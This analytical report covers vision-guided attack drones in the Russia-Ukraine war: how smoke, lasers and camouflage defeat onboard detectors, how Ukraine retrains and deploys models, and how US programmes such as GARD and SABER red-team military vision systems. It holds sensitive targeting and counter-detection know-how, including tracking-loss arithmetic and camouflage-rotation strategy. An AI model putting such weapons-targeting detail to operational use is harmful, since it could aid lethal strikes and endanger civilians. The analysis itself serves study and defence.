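A smaller smoke screen failed near Siversk in June 2025. At least one vehicle in a Russian column of a tank and three fighting vehicles released smoke, but Ukrainian drones spotted the column and the defenders hit all four vehicles. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s tanks hid behind smoke* (2025) calls the trick "dead" in its headline, but one attack is too little evidence for that. The column was moving in daylight, so drones may have found it before the smoke spread, and smoke grenades cover far less ground than a dozen smoke-generating vehicles.

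Russian forces have since looked for ways to lay smoke for small groups of infantry. In January 2026, defence ministry sources told Izvestia that ground robots had begun carrying smoke pots to chosen positions, according to *Закрытые «глаза»*, VPK.name's repost of the newspaper's article. In June, Argumenty i Fakty's *Смерть ВСУ из ниоткуда* (2026) reported that drones were laying aerosol screens so that assault troops could approach unnoticed. Both claims come from the Russian side. The US Army also used a cargo drone to release smoke and conceal soldiers at an exercise in Georgia in February (Herrera, 2026, *Unseen and unmatched*).

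How well smoke works against thermal cameras depends on the size and material of its particles. Particles much smaller than the wavelength scatter radiation weakly, so a fine smoke that looks solid white to the eye can be fairly transparent at 10 micrometres. Larger particles, or materials that absorb heat radiation, can make the smoke opaque at that wavelength too. *New Army smokescreen disables radar tracking, infrared and more* (Szondy, 2026) reports that the US Army is testing a screen meant to block visible light, night vision, infrared sensors and radar.

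A Russian shotgun round would have a similar effect by covering the lens. UNITED24 Media's *Russian Forces Reportedly Developing Blinding Shotgun Ammunition to Counter FPV Drones, Video* describes a video of the round releasing a sticky red cloud that hardens on the camera. The round appears to be in testing, and it probably works only when the drone is within a few metres. At that distance, a blinded drone may still hit the shooter.

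### Second cameras, filters and attacks from several directions

The most effective response is to add a sensor that works in another band. A drone with both a daylight and a thermal camera can keep following its target if a visible laser or ordinary smoke affects only the daylight camera. According to StrategyPage's *The Fog Of War In Ukraine*, fog and mist already hamper basic FPV drones, and the solution is a more expensive drone that also detects heat. Maurin's prices suggest that such a drone can cost about six times as much as a basic one, so armies are unlikely to fit thermal cameras to all their drones.

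The software also has to detect when a camera has stopped being useful. Suppose a drone has three cameras, each of which independently finds a vehicle 60 per cent of the time, and the software accepts a target when at least two cameras find it. The software then finds 65 per cent of vehicles. If a laser blinds one camera and the rule stays the same, the other two must both find the vehicle, and the figure drops to 36 per cent. If the software instead ignores the blinded camera and accepts a detection from either of the others, it finds 84 per cent, but with more false alarms. A blinded camera should be fairly easy to detect, because a saturated picture has a large patch of pixels at their maximum value.

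Filters are cheaper but less flexible. The infrared filter in a daylight camera already blocks light from a near-infrared lamp, but a night camera has to work without one. Lasers are harder to filter out. *Laser Safety Calculations for Imaging Sensors* explains that conventional filters block only specific wavelengths, while lasers are available at nearly any visible wavelength, so a filter against one colour leaves the camera exposed to others.

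Peng and colleagues tried to protect a camera from lasers across the whole visible range. They put a specially shaped optical element in front of the lens to spread out the laser light, and trained a network to sharpen the blurred picture. The system is designed for lasers up to a million times as strong as the saturation level. But the camera they modelled has an exposure of a tenth of a second, during which a Hornet diving at 200 km/h would travel about 5.6 metres. A drone would need much shorter exposures, and a computer that is small enough to carry and can run the network.

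Attacking from several directions avoids some of these problems because a laser can usually point at only one drone at a time. The War Zone therefore suggests mounting several dazzlers around a vehicle, which would raise the cost of the defence. Ukrainian crews already send more than one drone at a single truck. In a video described in Libertatea's *Armata rusă își apără transporturile de arme cu soldați* (2026), one Hornet fails to explode and a second destroys the truck. The crew may have sent two just to improve its chances, but doing so would also help against a dazzler. It would help less against smoke, which can hide a vehicle from every side.

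### Finding a moving truck again

If a drone has only one camera, it can continue on its last estimated course until the picture returns. This works well against a moored ship or a parked bomber, but a truck may have moved a long way in the meantime.

Suppose a Hornet diving at 200 km/h loses the picture 400 metres from a truck that is crossing its path at 60 km/h, or 16.7 metres per second. For the Hornet camera assumed earlier, the table shows how far the truck moves in the picture if the drone keeps pointing at the truck's last recorded position. The last column gives the error if the software instead assumes a constant speed and the driver brakes hard, at 5 metres per second squared.

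| Picture lost for | Truck travels | Drone's remaining distance | Truck's shift in the picture | Error in predicted position if the driver brakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 8 m | 372 m | 25 pixels | 0.6 m |
| 1 s | 17 m | 344 m | 54 pixels | 2.5 m |
| 2 s | 33 m | 289 m | 128 pixels | 10 m |
| 3 s | 50 m | 233 m | 238 pixels | 22.5 m |

Many trackers search only a small area around the target's last position, to save computing time and avoid similar objects nearby. After half a second, an 8-metre truck has moved about one length, and the tracker may well find it. After two seconds, the truck has moved more than four lengths and looks nearly 40 per cent larger, so a simple tracker will probably lose it.

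If the software predicts the truck's motion and the driver keeps a steady speed, the truck reappears where predicted, however long the gap. If the driver brakes, the error grows with the square of the time (½ × 5 × *t*²). A drone aimed at the middle of the truck would still hit it as long as the error stayed below 4 metres, and the error takes about 1.3 seconds to grow that large. Blinding the camera only in the last second before impact would therefore do little against software that predicts the truck's movement, though it might defeat a human pilot.

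A longer gap forces the software to search a longer stretch of road, and another vehicle may match the stored image closely enough for the tracker to lock on to it. On a road that civilians also use, that vehicle could be a private car.

A detector can reduce this risk by checking what kind of object the tracker has found. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection* (2026), which concerns surveillance cameras that watch for drones, calls frame-by-frame detection essential for finding a target again after tracking fails. But guidance then depends on the detector a second time. Stripes painted on a truck normally stop mattering once a pilot has marked the truck by hand. If smoke then breaks the lock and the pilot has lost contact with the drone, the detector has to find the truck by itself, and the stripes may matter again.

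## How vision models are retrained and returned to the front

Striped trucks stop being out of distribution once a detector has trained on enough pictures of them. First, someone has to notice the stripes, find footage and label it. After training, the developers have to check the new model, shrink it to fit the drone's computer and get it to the crews. Nobody has published a dated account of one Ukrainian update from start to finish, but officials, companies and reporters have described many of the steps separately.

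### Noticing a new disguise

A detector leaves no record of the trucks it misses. If a unit saves only the clips in which the software drew a box, its archive will contain few of the trucks that the software fails to recognise, and training on those clips will improve the software little. The most useful clips are those in which an operator marked a vehicle by hand because no box had appeared. Reconnaissance drones watching the same road can also film trucks that an attack drone missed.

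The stripes were easy to notice because photographs of them spread online within days. A subtler change, such as a new shade of green, might show up only as a slow decline in the number of prompts, which crews could easily blame on the weather or lighter traffic.

### Collecting and labelling pictures

An attack drone destroys its camera on impact, so its footage survives only if the crew received it by radio. Humphreys thought a detector would need thousands of images of dazzle-painted vehicles. UNIAN's *Україна "дарує" союзникам 5 мільйонів відео з війни для навчання ШІ*, which relays a New York Times report, gives a figure of thousands or tens of thousands of images for each type of target.

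The images also have to differ from one another. In a hypothetical case, a drone that keeps a truck in view for 8 seconds at 30 frames a second records 240 frames, but neighbouring frames are almost identical. Keeping two frames a second leaves 16. Collecting 3,000 images would then require about 190 encounters with striped trucks, which would take 19 days at ten encounters a day and less than four days at 50. A rare disguise is therefore slow to train against, but it also protects few trucks, so the delay does less harm.

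Ukraine has far more video than labelled pictures. Ritters (2026), in *Ukraine is now the world's AI war lab*, puts the country's archive at more than 2 million hours (228 years), with over five terabytes added every day. The total is probably out of date, because VPK.name's repost of Forces News gives the same 228 years for 2024. Hunder's Reuters report *Ukraine collects vast war data trove to train AI models* (December 2024) already mentioned "millions of hours" of footage.

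The labelled collection contains 5 million frames, according to a defence ministry announcement of 10 August 2026 in Interfax-Ukraine's *Українські оборонні компанії тренуватимуть власний ШІ на платформі Avengers Labs*. The archive's two million hours would contain 216 billion frames at 30 frames a second. If the labelled frames come from that archive, about one frame in 43,000 is labelled. UNIAN describes the collection as 5 million videos, which seems to confuse videos with frames.

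Ukraina.ru's *Шесть миллионов кадров* (2026), an article from a Russian state outlet, objects that Ukraine's collection of labelled frames would amount to only about 46 hours of video if the frames were consecutive. The article puts the total at 6 million frames, although 46 hours at 30 frames a second is about 5 million. Even 5 million would be about 15 times as many images as COCO contains. The article gives no evidence that Ukraine chose consecutive frames, but it is right that the number of distinct scenes matters more than the number of frames.

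A small team could label pictures of one new disguise in about a day. If 3,000 images contain two vehicles each and a person needs 15 seconds to draw and check each box, the work takes 25 hours. Labellers can work faster if an existing detector proposes the boxes and they only correct them, but this works badly for a new disguise because the detector misses many of the vehicles.

Companies also sell labelling. UNITED24 Media reports that the American firm Enabled Intelligence has processed Ukrainian combat footage and says this will drastically cut training time by removing the need for manual validation. The time saving is the vendor's own claim. A ready-made dataset also cannot include paint first used after the footage was collected.

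### Ukraine's shared training platform

Most of the labelled frames come from DELTA, the battle-management system through which Ukrainian units share drone video and other information. Companies train models on the frames through the ministry's platform, Avengers Labs, which according to Ukraina.ru draws on the Brave1 Dataroom, a secure store of combat data. In UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine’s Exclusive War Data Trains AI*, the ministry's inspector general, Yurii Myronenko, says developers submit their training and validation code to the platform, where the training takes place, and cannot copy the data. UNIAN reports that companies pay nothing but must give the Ukrainian army licences for any software they develop.

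More than 30 Ukrainian companies were training models there by late September 2026, and three of the resulting products were in use on the battlefield, according to the ministry's figures in LB.ua's *Британські оборонні компанії отримають доступ до української ШІ-платформи Avengers Labs* (2026). A month earlier the ministry had counted more than 70 AI and machine-vision systems used to strike targets, so developers probably trained most of those on other data. It is unclear whether the Hornet's model is one of the three.

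The platform's best-known result is for software that runs on servers. The ministry says its automatic detection system analyses over 100,000 drone video streams a month and finds 70 per cent of all enemy targets in real time. Janes, a defence publisher, repeats the figure and attributes it to the ministry. Nobody can count every target in 100,000 streams, so the 70 per cent presumably refers to a sample in which people had marked the targets. Targets that both the software and those people missed would be left out, which would make the figure too high. The ministry gave no false alarm rate and no separate result for camouflaged vehicles.

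The rules that protect the data can slow an update. *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that the ministry anonymises the footage and releases it after a delay to avoid endangering soldiers. The length of the delay is not public. If it is two weeks, a company relying on the platform cannot start training on a new pattern until two weeks after a drone first films it.

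According to Ukraina.ru, engineers will struggle to work out why a model mistook a wooden dummy for a self-propelled gun if nobody outside the platform may see the frames that caused the error. The outlet is hostile to the project and cites no users, but the difficulty follows from the access rules that Ukrainian officials describe. The outlet also warns that a systematic labelling error would affect every company that trains on the shared data. If one type of dummy were labelled as a real tank, for example, 30 companies could end up with models that attack it.

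Foreign companies have waited much longer. Ukraine announced on 12 March 2026 that it would open its battlefield data to allies, according to Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies’ AI models* (2026). Britain signed an access agreement on 24 August and a month later invited up to a dozen companies to apply, more than six months after Ukraine's announcement. Applicants then faced several weeks of selection and Ukrainian export-control checks. This delay came from setting up access, so later updates by the same companies should be much faster.

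### The A1 centre

Ukraine's Ministry of Defence set up the Defense AI Center "A1" in March 2026. The ministry writes in *Defense AI Center “A1”* that the center should "shorten the path from battlefield experience to technological solutions". Its main task is data processing, including setting common rules for the quality, protection and use of training data.

Several outlets report that Britain gave the centre £500,000. The figure comes from a British government statement, quoted in RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine adopts AI on battlefield with UK support* (2026), which describes a "team of experts, backed by £500,000". That would pay ten engineers for one year at £50,000 each. It is a useful start for a small team, but would cover little of the cost of the computers needed to serve hundreds of drone makers.

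Danylo Tsvok, who heads A1, told Macaulay (2026) that A1 would build simulation environments where developers can test algorithms on real battlefield data before sending them to the front. In *Ukraine gets down to AI business*, Macaulay asks whether central oversight might slow an industry that has relied on small, fast-moving workshops, and cites K4 as a discouraging precedent. K4, a government accelerator for military AI start-ups announced in July 2025, offered $250,000 grants to four teams but never named the winners.

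Common standards could still save time, because if two drone units use different names for the same truck, someone has to reconcile their labels before a model can train on both sets. A1 has published no figures showing whether updates have become faster since it opened.

### Making synthetic pictures

Developers who cannot wait for enough footage can generate images of the new disguise. They can add stripes to a 3D model of a KamAZ truck and render it at many angles and distances, or paint stripes over trucks in photographs they have already labelled. A single clear photograph from Telegram may be enough to copy the pattern. Because the software sets the position of each rendered truck, it can also draw the labelling box around it automatically.

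Synthetic pictures have to reproduce the camera's faults as well as the paint. At 400 metres, narrow stripes would blur into grey on the camera assumed earlier for the Hornet. If the synthetic pictures show crisp stripes at that distance, the model will learn to rely on a feature that the drone's camera cannot pick up. Results also differ between simulations, as they did for the five-colour camouflage that Yeghiazaryan and colleagues tested. A model that does well on synthetic trucks therefore still needs testing on some real ones.

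Developers can also generate hundreds of paint patterns that no Russian unit has used, so that the model learns to rely less on paint. In adversarial training, they compute the patterns that cause the current model the most errors and train it on those. Ukrainian officials have described simulation as a way to test models, but they haven't said whether Ukrainian companies use synthetic pictures for training.

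### Checking that the model still recognises old targets

If developers continue training an existing model only on pictures of striped trucks, it gets better at recognising them but can get worse at recognising plain trucks or tanks, because the training changes the same internal numbers that the model uses to recognise everything else. Engineers call this catastrophic forgetting. The usual remedy is to mix old pictures with the new ones, so that the training also corrects mistakes on plain trucks and tanks.

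The old pictures have to cover different conditions as well as different targets. UNIAN mentions tanks in winter and trucks at night among the categories on Ukraine's platform. Retraining on summer footage in June could make the model worse at recognizing trucks on snow, and crews might not find out until December. Developers can catch this by keeping a fixed set of test pictures for every target and condition, separate from the training data, and comparing the old and new models on each group.

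A model's average detection rate can hide the damage an update does to its detection of plain trucks. Suppose an update raises the detection of striped trucks from 40 to 80 per cent but lowers the detection of plain ones from 80 to 70 per cent. If 30 per cent of trucks have stripes, the average rises from 68 to 73 per cent, and the update looks like a success. If only 5 per cent have stripes, the average falls from 78 to 70.5 per cent. The stripes then lower Ukraine's average detection rate by 2 percentage points, and the update meant to counter them lowers it by another 7.5.

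According to UNIAN, developers judge a model by its false detections and missed targets before they load it onto a drone. Neither the ministry nor the companies have published a comparison of a model's results on old targets before and after an update.

### Fitting the model to the drone

A model that passes its tests on a server may be too large or slow for a cheap onboard chip. During training, each of its internal numbers usually takes up 4 bytes, so a detector with 10 million of them needs 40 megabytes. Developers can compress the model by storing each number in a single byte, which is called quantisation. This cuts the detector to 10 megabytes and usually lets the chip run it faster, but each number can then take only 256 values. If the numbers range from −1 to 1, neighbouring values are about 0.008 apart, and any number within about 0.004 of zero is rounded to zero.

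The rounding often does little harm on average, but it can cause the model to miss a vehicle close to the confidence threshold. A striped truck that scored 0.52 on the server might score 0.47 on the drone and go undetected at a threshold of 0.5. Developers therefore have to repeat their tests after compression, on the chip the drone will carry. Ukraina.ru warns that careless quantisation can ruin a model's ability to recognise targets. The same article adds that a model trained on footage from cheap, shaky front-line cameras may lose accuracy when a NATO country uses it with better optics, because it was not trained on clean pictures.

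Better chips would relax these limits. Britain and Ukraine plan to explore low-power AI chips for drones, according to the UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology* (2026). The project is at an early stage and won't help drones now in service.

The last step is to copy the new model onto the drones, including those already in a unit's store. A unit can switch in an evening if its crews can do this with a laptop, but if only the factory can do it, the unit must first use up its old stock. With 200 drones in store and 20 launches a day, that would take ten days. More than 200 Ukrainian companies make AI drones, and they use a variety of cameras and computers, so each may have to adapt the model to its own hardware and test it.

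### Where the time goes

The table divides an invented update of 14 days into its steps.

| Step | Days | What could make it longer |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the new paint | 2 | Missed trucks leave no record |
| Collecting footage | 5 | Few painted trucks, or a security delay on the data |
| Labelling | 1 | Errors that someone has to find and correct |
| Training | 1 | A shortage of computers |
| Checking old targets | 1 | A failed test, which means training again |
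| Compressing and testing on the drone's chip | 1 | Many types of chip and camera |
| Installing | 3 | Old stock, or updates only at the factory |

Computing is probably a small part of the total time. If a graphics card can process 100 pictures a second during training, 50 passes over 30,000 pictures take about four hours. A card twice as fast would save two hours out of 14 days. The Institute for the Study of War reported in 2025 that Ukraine was short of computing power and of people with AI experience, so a company might wait longer for a free machine or engineer than for the training run.

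Public statements about update speed are vague. Brave1's spokesman said Ukraine was adapting "continuously", and Chicago, the deputy commander in the Omega unit, told Okunev that his side kept updating its software. Chicago meant Russian defences in general, so the updates may concern navigation or jamming as much as recognition. Ukraina.ru writes, without naming a source, that front-line development brings changes every week. None of them gives the time between the first sighting of a disguise and the first flight of a model trained on it. A small fix could plausibly take a week, and a model that has to pass through the shared platform could take much longer.

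### Russian data and updates

In October 2026, Russia's Ministry of Defence announced its own data service for drone developers. The service provides video from FPV, multicopter and fixed-wing drone operations, and more than 40 organisations have connected to it, according to Militarnyi's *Russia Gives Drone Developers Access to a Large Video Dataset for AI Training*. The ministry has also written a common classifier, apparently a standard list of object categories for labelling. Developers upload their results, and the service checks them for completeness and format, but such checks can't detect incorrect labels.

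The ministry said it planned to put the trained models into combat drones. But Russia already had drones that could recognise objects, including the one that exploded in Zaporizhzhia in July, so their developers must have used other training data. Militarnyi's report of the announcement gives neither the size of the collection nor the speed of updates.

The Institute for the Study of War judged in June 2025 that Russia would need an elaborate cloud system to collect front-line data and train its drones systematically. It also thought the Kremlin's growing control over volunteer developers might hold back their work. The new service meets part of the need for a cloud system, but a shared archive does not guarantee quick updates. *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine has changed*, from the Ukrainian outlet Frontliner, reports that Russia acknowledges shortages of chips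 and skilled staff in its national AI strategy, and that China supplies components, technology and expertise. Small detectors can run on commercial hardware, so these shortages may limit the number of updates more than they limit any single drone.

Wreckage could provide better evidence of how often Russia retrains its vision models. If investigators recovered readable model files from drones shot down on different dates, they could see when the weights changed and compare how the versions perform on the same images. The computing module from Zaporizhzhia was unencrypted, which suggests this is feasible, but nobody has published such a comparison.

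### How much protection a new pattern buys

How much Russia gains by changing its paint depends on how long each pattern lasts compared with the time Ukraine needs to retrain. Suppose a model detects 80 per cent of trucks in familiar paint and 40 per cent of those in a new pattern, and Russia paints 30 per cent of its trucks. When a new pattern appears, average detection falls to

0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 40 = 68 per cent.

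Retraining takes 14 days and restores detection to 80 per cent. If Russia changes the pattern every 60 days, detection is 68 per cent for 14 days and 80 per cent for the other 46, an average of about 77 per cent. If Russia changes it every 14 days, each update arrives just as the pattern it was made for disappears, and the average stays at 68 per cent. If an update takes *L* days and the pattern changes every *T* days, the average is 80 − 12*L*/*T* per cent, provided *L* is no longer than *T*. The table shows the average for other cases.

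| New pattern every | Update takes 7 days | Update takes 14 days | Update takes 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 79% | 77% | 74% |
| 30 days | 77% | 74% | 69% |
| 14 days | 74% | 68% | 68% |

The average understates how useful the paint is to the driver of a painted truck. With a 14-day update, the model detects about 71 per cent of painted trucks over the whole period if the pattern changes every 60 days, but only 40 per cent if it changes every 14 days.

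The calculation assumes that Russia repaints all its painted trucks on the same day, every new pattern is equally unfamiliar, all Ukrainian drones receive the update at once, and retraining fully restores detection without making the model forget earlier training. Different assumptions can shift the result in either side's favour. If retraining raises detection of the new pattern only to 70 per cent, the 60-day average is about 75 per cent instead of 77. If the model has learned from earlier patterns and starts at 60 per cent on each new one, changing the paint every 14 days brings the average down only to 74 per cent.

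The least realistic assumption is that all the painted trucks get the new pattern at once. Soldiers have to paint each truck, whereas a developer can copy one model file to thousands of drones. Suppose the new pattern spreads steadily and takes 30 days to reach all the painted trucks, while the rest keep the old, familiar one. During the 14 days before the update arrives, an average of only 7 per cent of all trucks have the new pattern, and average detection falls by about 3 percentage points instead of 12. However, there would be fewer newly painted trucks to film at first, so collecting the pictures might take longer.

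### The cost of a broader target class

Developers could avoid this race by training a model to recognise an army truck in any paint, but De Cubber's warning about school buses is a reason they might hesitate. Forest-green paint and the "Z" symbol on Russian vehicles would be obvious cues for a recognition model, as RFE/RL notes. Civilian companies also use KamAZ trucks, so a model that learns to ignore paint loses those cues, which may be among the few visible differences between a military truck and a civilian one.

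The harm depends on the mix of traffic, and the Hornet's targets include trucks on roads that soldiers and civilians share. Suppose 20 military and 1,000 civilian vehicles pass along a road, and a model detects 80 per cent of the military ones, or 16. If it also flags 1 per cent of the civilian vehicles, it raises 10 false alarms, and 16 of its 26 detections are correct. If the broader class raises the false-alarm rate to 3 per cent, there are 30 false alarms, and only 16 of 46 detections are correct. The last two rows show how many civilian vehicles an operator would still approve for attack.

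| | 1% false alarms | 3% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles flagged | 16 | 16 |
| Civilian vehicles flagged | 10 | 30 |
| Correct share of detections | 62% | 35% |
| Civilian vehicles approved if the operator rejects 90% of false alarms | 1 | 3 |
| Civilian vehicles approved if the operator rejects 50% | 5 | 15 |

The broader class is meant to find more military vehicles, so the comparison should also include that gain. If it raises detection from 68 to 80 per cent, the model finds 2.4 more of the 20 military vehicles on average and flags 20 more civilian ones. On a road that only the army uses, the same model would produce almost no such false alarms.

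Training on the stripes alone should cause far fewer false alarms, because few civilians drive striped trucks and the model can keep ignoring ordinary ones, though it will need another update each time the pattern changes. Developers can also raise the confidence threshold of a more broadly trained model to bring its false alarms back down, but it will then miss more military vehicles, perhaps including the painted ones.

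Published error rates are hard to use without knowing how developers calculated them. UNIAN reports that the head of a company that trained a combat model on Ukraine's platform said the model's false-alarm rate was below 5 per cent. If he meant that fewer than 5 per cent of its detections were wrong, the model would be very accurate. If he meant that it wrongly flagged just under 5 per cent of civilian vehicles, then on the road in the example it would raise almost 50 false alarms alongside 16 correct detections, so only about a quarter of its detections would be right. The result also came from training, so it may not hold on an unfamiliar road.

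### What the operator can correct

Myronenko says that the software recommends a strike and the operator decides. The table shows that this check can prevent most of the harm if the operator rejects nearly all the false alarms. At long range, though, the operator may have little more information than the model. If most of the false alarms are civilian trucks that resemble military ones, they are also the hardest for a person to reject.

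More false alarms also leave less time for each decision. In the example, the operator has to judge 46 prompts instead of 26 to find the same 16 military vehicles. Critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined the early use of AI in American targeting in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced harm to civilians. Those strikes didn't use small detectors on attack drones, so the finding is only a general reason for caution about human checks.

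The operator's decisions can also improve the next model if crews save them. Each civilian truck that an operator correctly rejects gives developers a labelled example of something the model should ignore, and these examples are hard to collect any other way. Mistaken approvals make the next model worse if crews record a civilian truck as a destroyed army truck, or a burning dummy as a tank.

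## Military tests of vision models under deliberate deception

Developers usually test a retrained model on pictures they chose themselves. An army has to let people try to fool the model to learn how it will cope with an enemy. In the best-known American attempt, which was closer to a game than an experiment, the participants fooled the model.

### The Marines and the person detector

*Four Battlegrounds*, a 2023 book by Paul Scharre, an Army veteran and former Pentagon policy analyst, describes a test of a robot that the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) was developing to detect people approaching an infantry squad in a city. Marines spent six days walking around in front of the robot to provide training data. On the seventh day, according to Business Insider, the robot stood in the middle of a traffic circle, and eight Marines tried to reach and touch it without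 being detected.

Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*, which quotes a book's account of the test, reports that all eight Marines evaded the camera. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two crept up under a cardboard box, giggling, and one walked while holding a stripped fir tree in front of him.

The detector had learned to recognise people walking upright, so a rolling body was unlike the examples it had been trained on. The box and the tree also hid most of the features it had learned. Phil Root, the DARPA official who told Scharre about the trial, explained that a tank looks like a tank even when it moves, whereas a person looks different when walking, standing or carrying a weapon. Vehicles should therefore be easier to learn, unless someone changes their shape, for example by building a shed on top.

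All eight Marines got through. If each had a 69 per cent chance of doing so, that would happen only one time in 20, so the true chance was probably higher. Counting each pair as a single attempt leaves at most six attempts and lowers that figure to 61 per cent.

The published accounts of the trial describe no control. They don't give the robot's false alarm rate or how often it detected Marines who walked up normally that day, and a detector that missed those Marines too would have produced the same score. Scharre himself told Task & Purpose that the result did not indicate what AI could do in 2023. The trial is still informative about opponents, because the Marines could choose any method and found several that worked within a day.

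### The Air Force's missile detector

Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports a different failure, which Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence officer, described in December 2021. An experimental target-recognition program did well when one sensor viewed a single surface-to-surface missile from the side and above. The Air Force then gave it data from another sensor, used to look for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but its confidence was 90 per cent.

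Nobody tried to deceive the program in this test. The sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles changed together, so it is unclear from the test which of them caused the drop. Simpson blamed the training data. The only public evidence is his spoken summary, which gives round numbers but no sample size or definition of a correct answer.

The high confidence is more worrying than the low accuracy. If the wrong detections scored around 0.9, a confidence threshold of 0.5 would let all of them through. A threshold of 0.95 would remove them, but it would also remove most of the correct detections if their scores were similar.

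### What calibration measures

A detector is well calibrated if its scores match how often it is right. Of 1,000 boxes that score 0.9, about 900 should contain the object on the label. To check this, testers sort the boxes into bands by score and compare each band's average score with the share of its boxes that are correct. The usual summary is the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ ÷ *N*) × |*a*ᵦ − *c*ᵦ|

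Here *n*ᵦ is the number of boxes in a band, *N* is the total number of boxes, *a*ᵦ is the share of the band's boxes that are correct, and *c*ᵦ is their average score. A perfectly calibrated detector has an error of zero. If every box in the Air Force test had scored 0.9 and a quarter had been correct, the error would have been 0.65.

Developers can often reduce calibration error by rescaling the scores using a separate set of labelled pictures, but the correction may fail on pictures of a different kind. A single figure for all conditions can also hide the error. Suppose a detector draws 900 boxes on ordinary roads and 100 in an area full of decoys, all with a score of 0.8. If 774 of the road boxes and 26 of the decoy-area boxes are correct, the calibration looks perfect because 800 of the 1,000 boxes are correct, even though only 26 per cent of those in the decoy area are.

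Calibration also doesn't account for the targets a detector misses, because the detector gives no confidence score to a truck it hasn't drawn a box around. The robot in the traffic circle could have been perfectly calibrated across the boxes it drew and still have missed all eight Marines.

### GARD's tools for testing defences

DARPA had already begun a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD). When DARPA (2019) announced it, the agency explained that existing defences protected models only against specific attacks defined in advance. GARD was meant to find defences that worked against broad categories of attack, and to develop a theory of why models are vulnerable.

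The best-documented products of DARPA's GARD programme are tools for testing. Armory, a virtual testbed, runs a defence against known attacks in a chosen scenario. Researchers can change the scenario and repeat the test, which makes it easier to compare defences from different teams. Armory uses an older code library, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. According to DARPA (2021), the library covers four kinds of attack: evasion, which fools a finished model; poisoning, which corrupts its training data; extraction, which copies the model; and inference, which recovers information about the training data.

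GARD also produced APRICOT, a dataset for studying how well physical adversarial patches work against object detectors in the real world. Google Research contributed a set of sample defences, or "test dummies", that illustrate common approaches.

DARPA's *GARD*, the agency's summary of the programme, lists these tools but gives no figures for how much any defence helped, so it does not show that GARD solved the problem. The tools can expose a weak defence before an army relies on it, but a defence that passes tests against known attacks may still fail against a new one. For example, a developer in 2019 could have tested a person detector against every published pattern without thinking to test it against a cardboard box.

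GARD's manager, Bruce Draper, said a related programme would deal more specifically with the military, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA’s New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks*.

### SABER's plan to attack military systems

DARPA's current programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), is building a red team, a group that plays the enemy, to attack military AI systems. DARPA started the programme because, according to its *SABER*, nobody had practically demonstrated adversarial attacks on AI in operational settings, and the security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown". That judgement concerns attacks designed to exploit AI, so it doesn't rule out that tyres or paint have already fooled a model in Ukraine.

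Lieutenant Colonel Nathaniel Bastian, who manages the programme, presented a 24-month plan to prospective contractors in March 2025. After four months of preparation, the red team would spend nine months attacking an autonomous ground vehicle and another nine attacking a rotary-wing drone. The last two months would be for writing up the results. Each exercise would have experiments at the end of months 1, 3, 6 and 9, so the red team could learn from one attempt before the next.

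The main measure for the ground vehicle is how far the red team can reduce its average speed, and for the drone it is how often a reconnaissance or strike mission fails. The red team may combine physical objects, computed attacks on the model, hacking and electronic warfare. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025) illustrates this with an example, labelled notional, of an infrared target-recognition system facing a decoy and a camouflaged object.

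The drone has an ordinary colour camera and a thermal camera. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) tells bidders that the red team must consider effects on more than one sensor. DARPA will also vary how much the red team knows about the system, which should help show how much secrecy protects a model.

Bastian wants to test the whole system because an enemy can attack more than the model. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, he says the surroundings, sensors, data and communication links are all potential weak points. His presentation includes altering the environment to corrupt later training data, which a mislabelled decoy could do.

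The programme rates the red team by the formula

*R* = 1 ÷ (*θ*ₚ*P* + *θ*ₜ*T* + *θ*𝒸*C*)

*P* is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. *T* and *C* are the time and cost of producing the attack, scaled for comparison, and the three weights *θ* add up to 1. The presentation also describes the numerator of *P* as the mission failure rate, but that would give a more damaging attack a lower rating, so the intended numerator must be performance under attack.

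A higher *R* doesn't necessarily mean that the red team has found a more serious weakness. Suppose an attack cuts a drone's mission success from 80 to 40 per cent, so *P* is 0.5. If *T* and *C* are also 0.5 and the weights are equal, *R* is 2. The goal for the last experiment is a rating 40 per cent above the baseline, which would be 2.8. The red team could reach it by cutting *T* and *C* to about 0.29 each, while the drone still completed 40 per cent of its missions. Cheaper attacks matter to an army, but anyone judging the drone's robustness would need to see *P* separately.

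SABER was still at an early stage in 2026. SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026), a copy of the official award notice, records a $3,888,370 contract for BAE Systems on 1 February. The American software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract on 4 May to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests.

DARPA appears to have published no results from the exercises. If the 24 months began with the BAE contract, the drone exercise would start in about March 2027. Some results may never become public, because the plan classifies part of the work.

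### Why an average score can mislead

An average score depends on how often each condition occurs in the test, whereas in combat the opponent influences how often it occurs. If a detector finds a fraction *a*ₖ of the trucks in condition *k*, and that condition makes up a share *w*ₖ of the test, the average is

*A* = Σ *w*ₖ*a*ₖ

The opponent can lower *A* by changing the shares, without making the model worse in any condition. The table gives an invented example.

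| Condition | Trucks detected | Share of test | Share after the enemy adapts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain truck on an open road | 90% | 80% | 10% |
| Plain truck partly under trees | 60% | 15% | 30% |
| Truck in unfamiliar paint, partly under trees | 20% | 5% | 60% |
| **Average detection rate** | | **82%** | **39%** |

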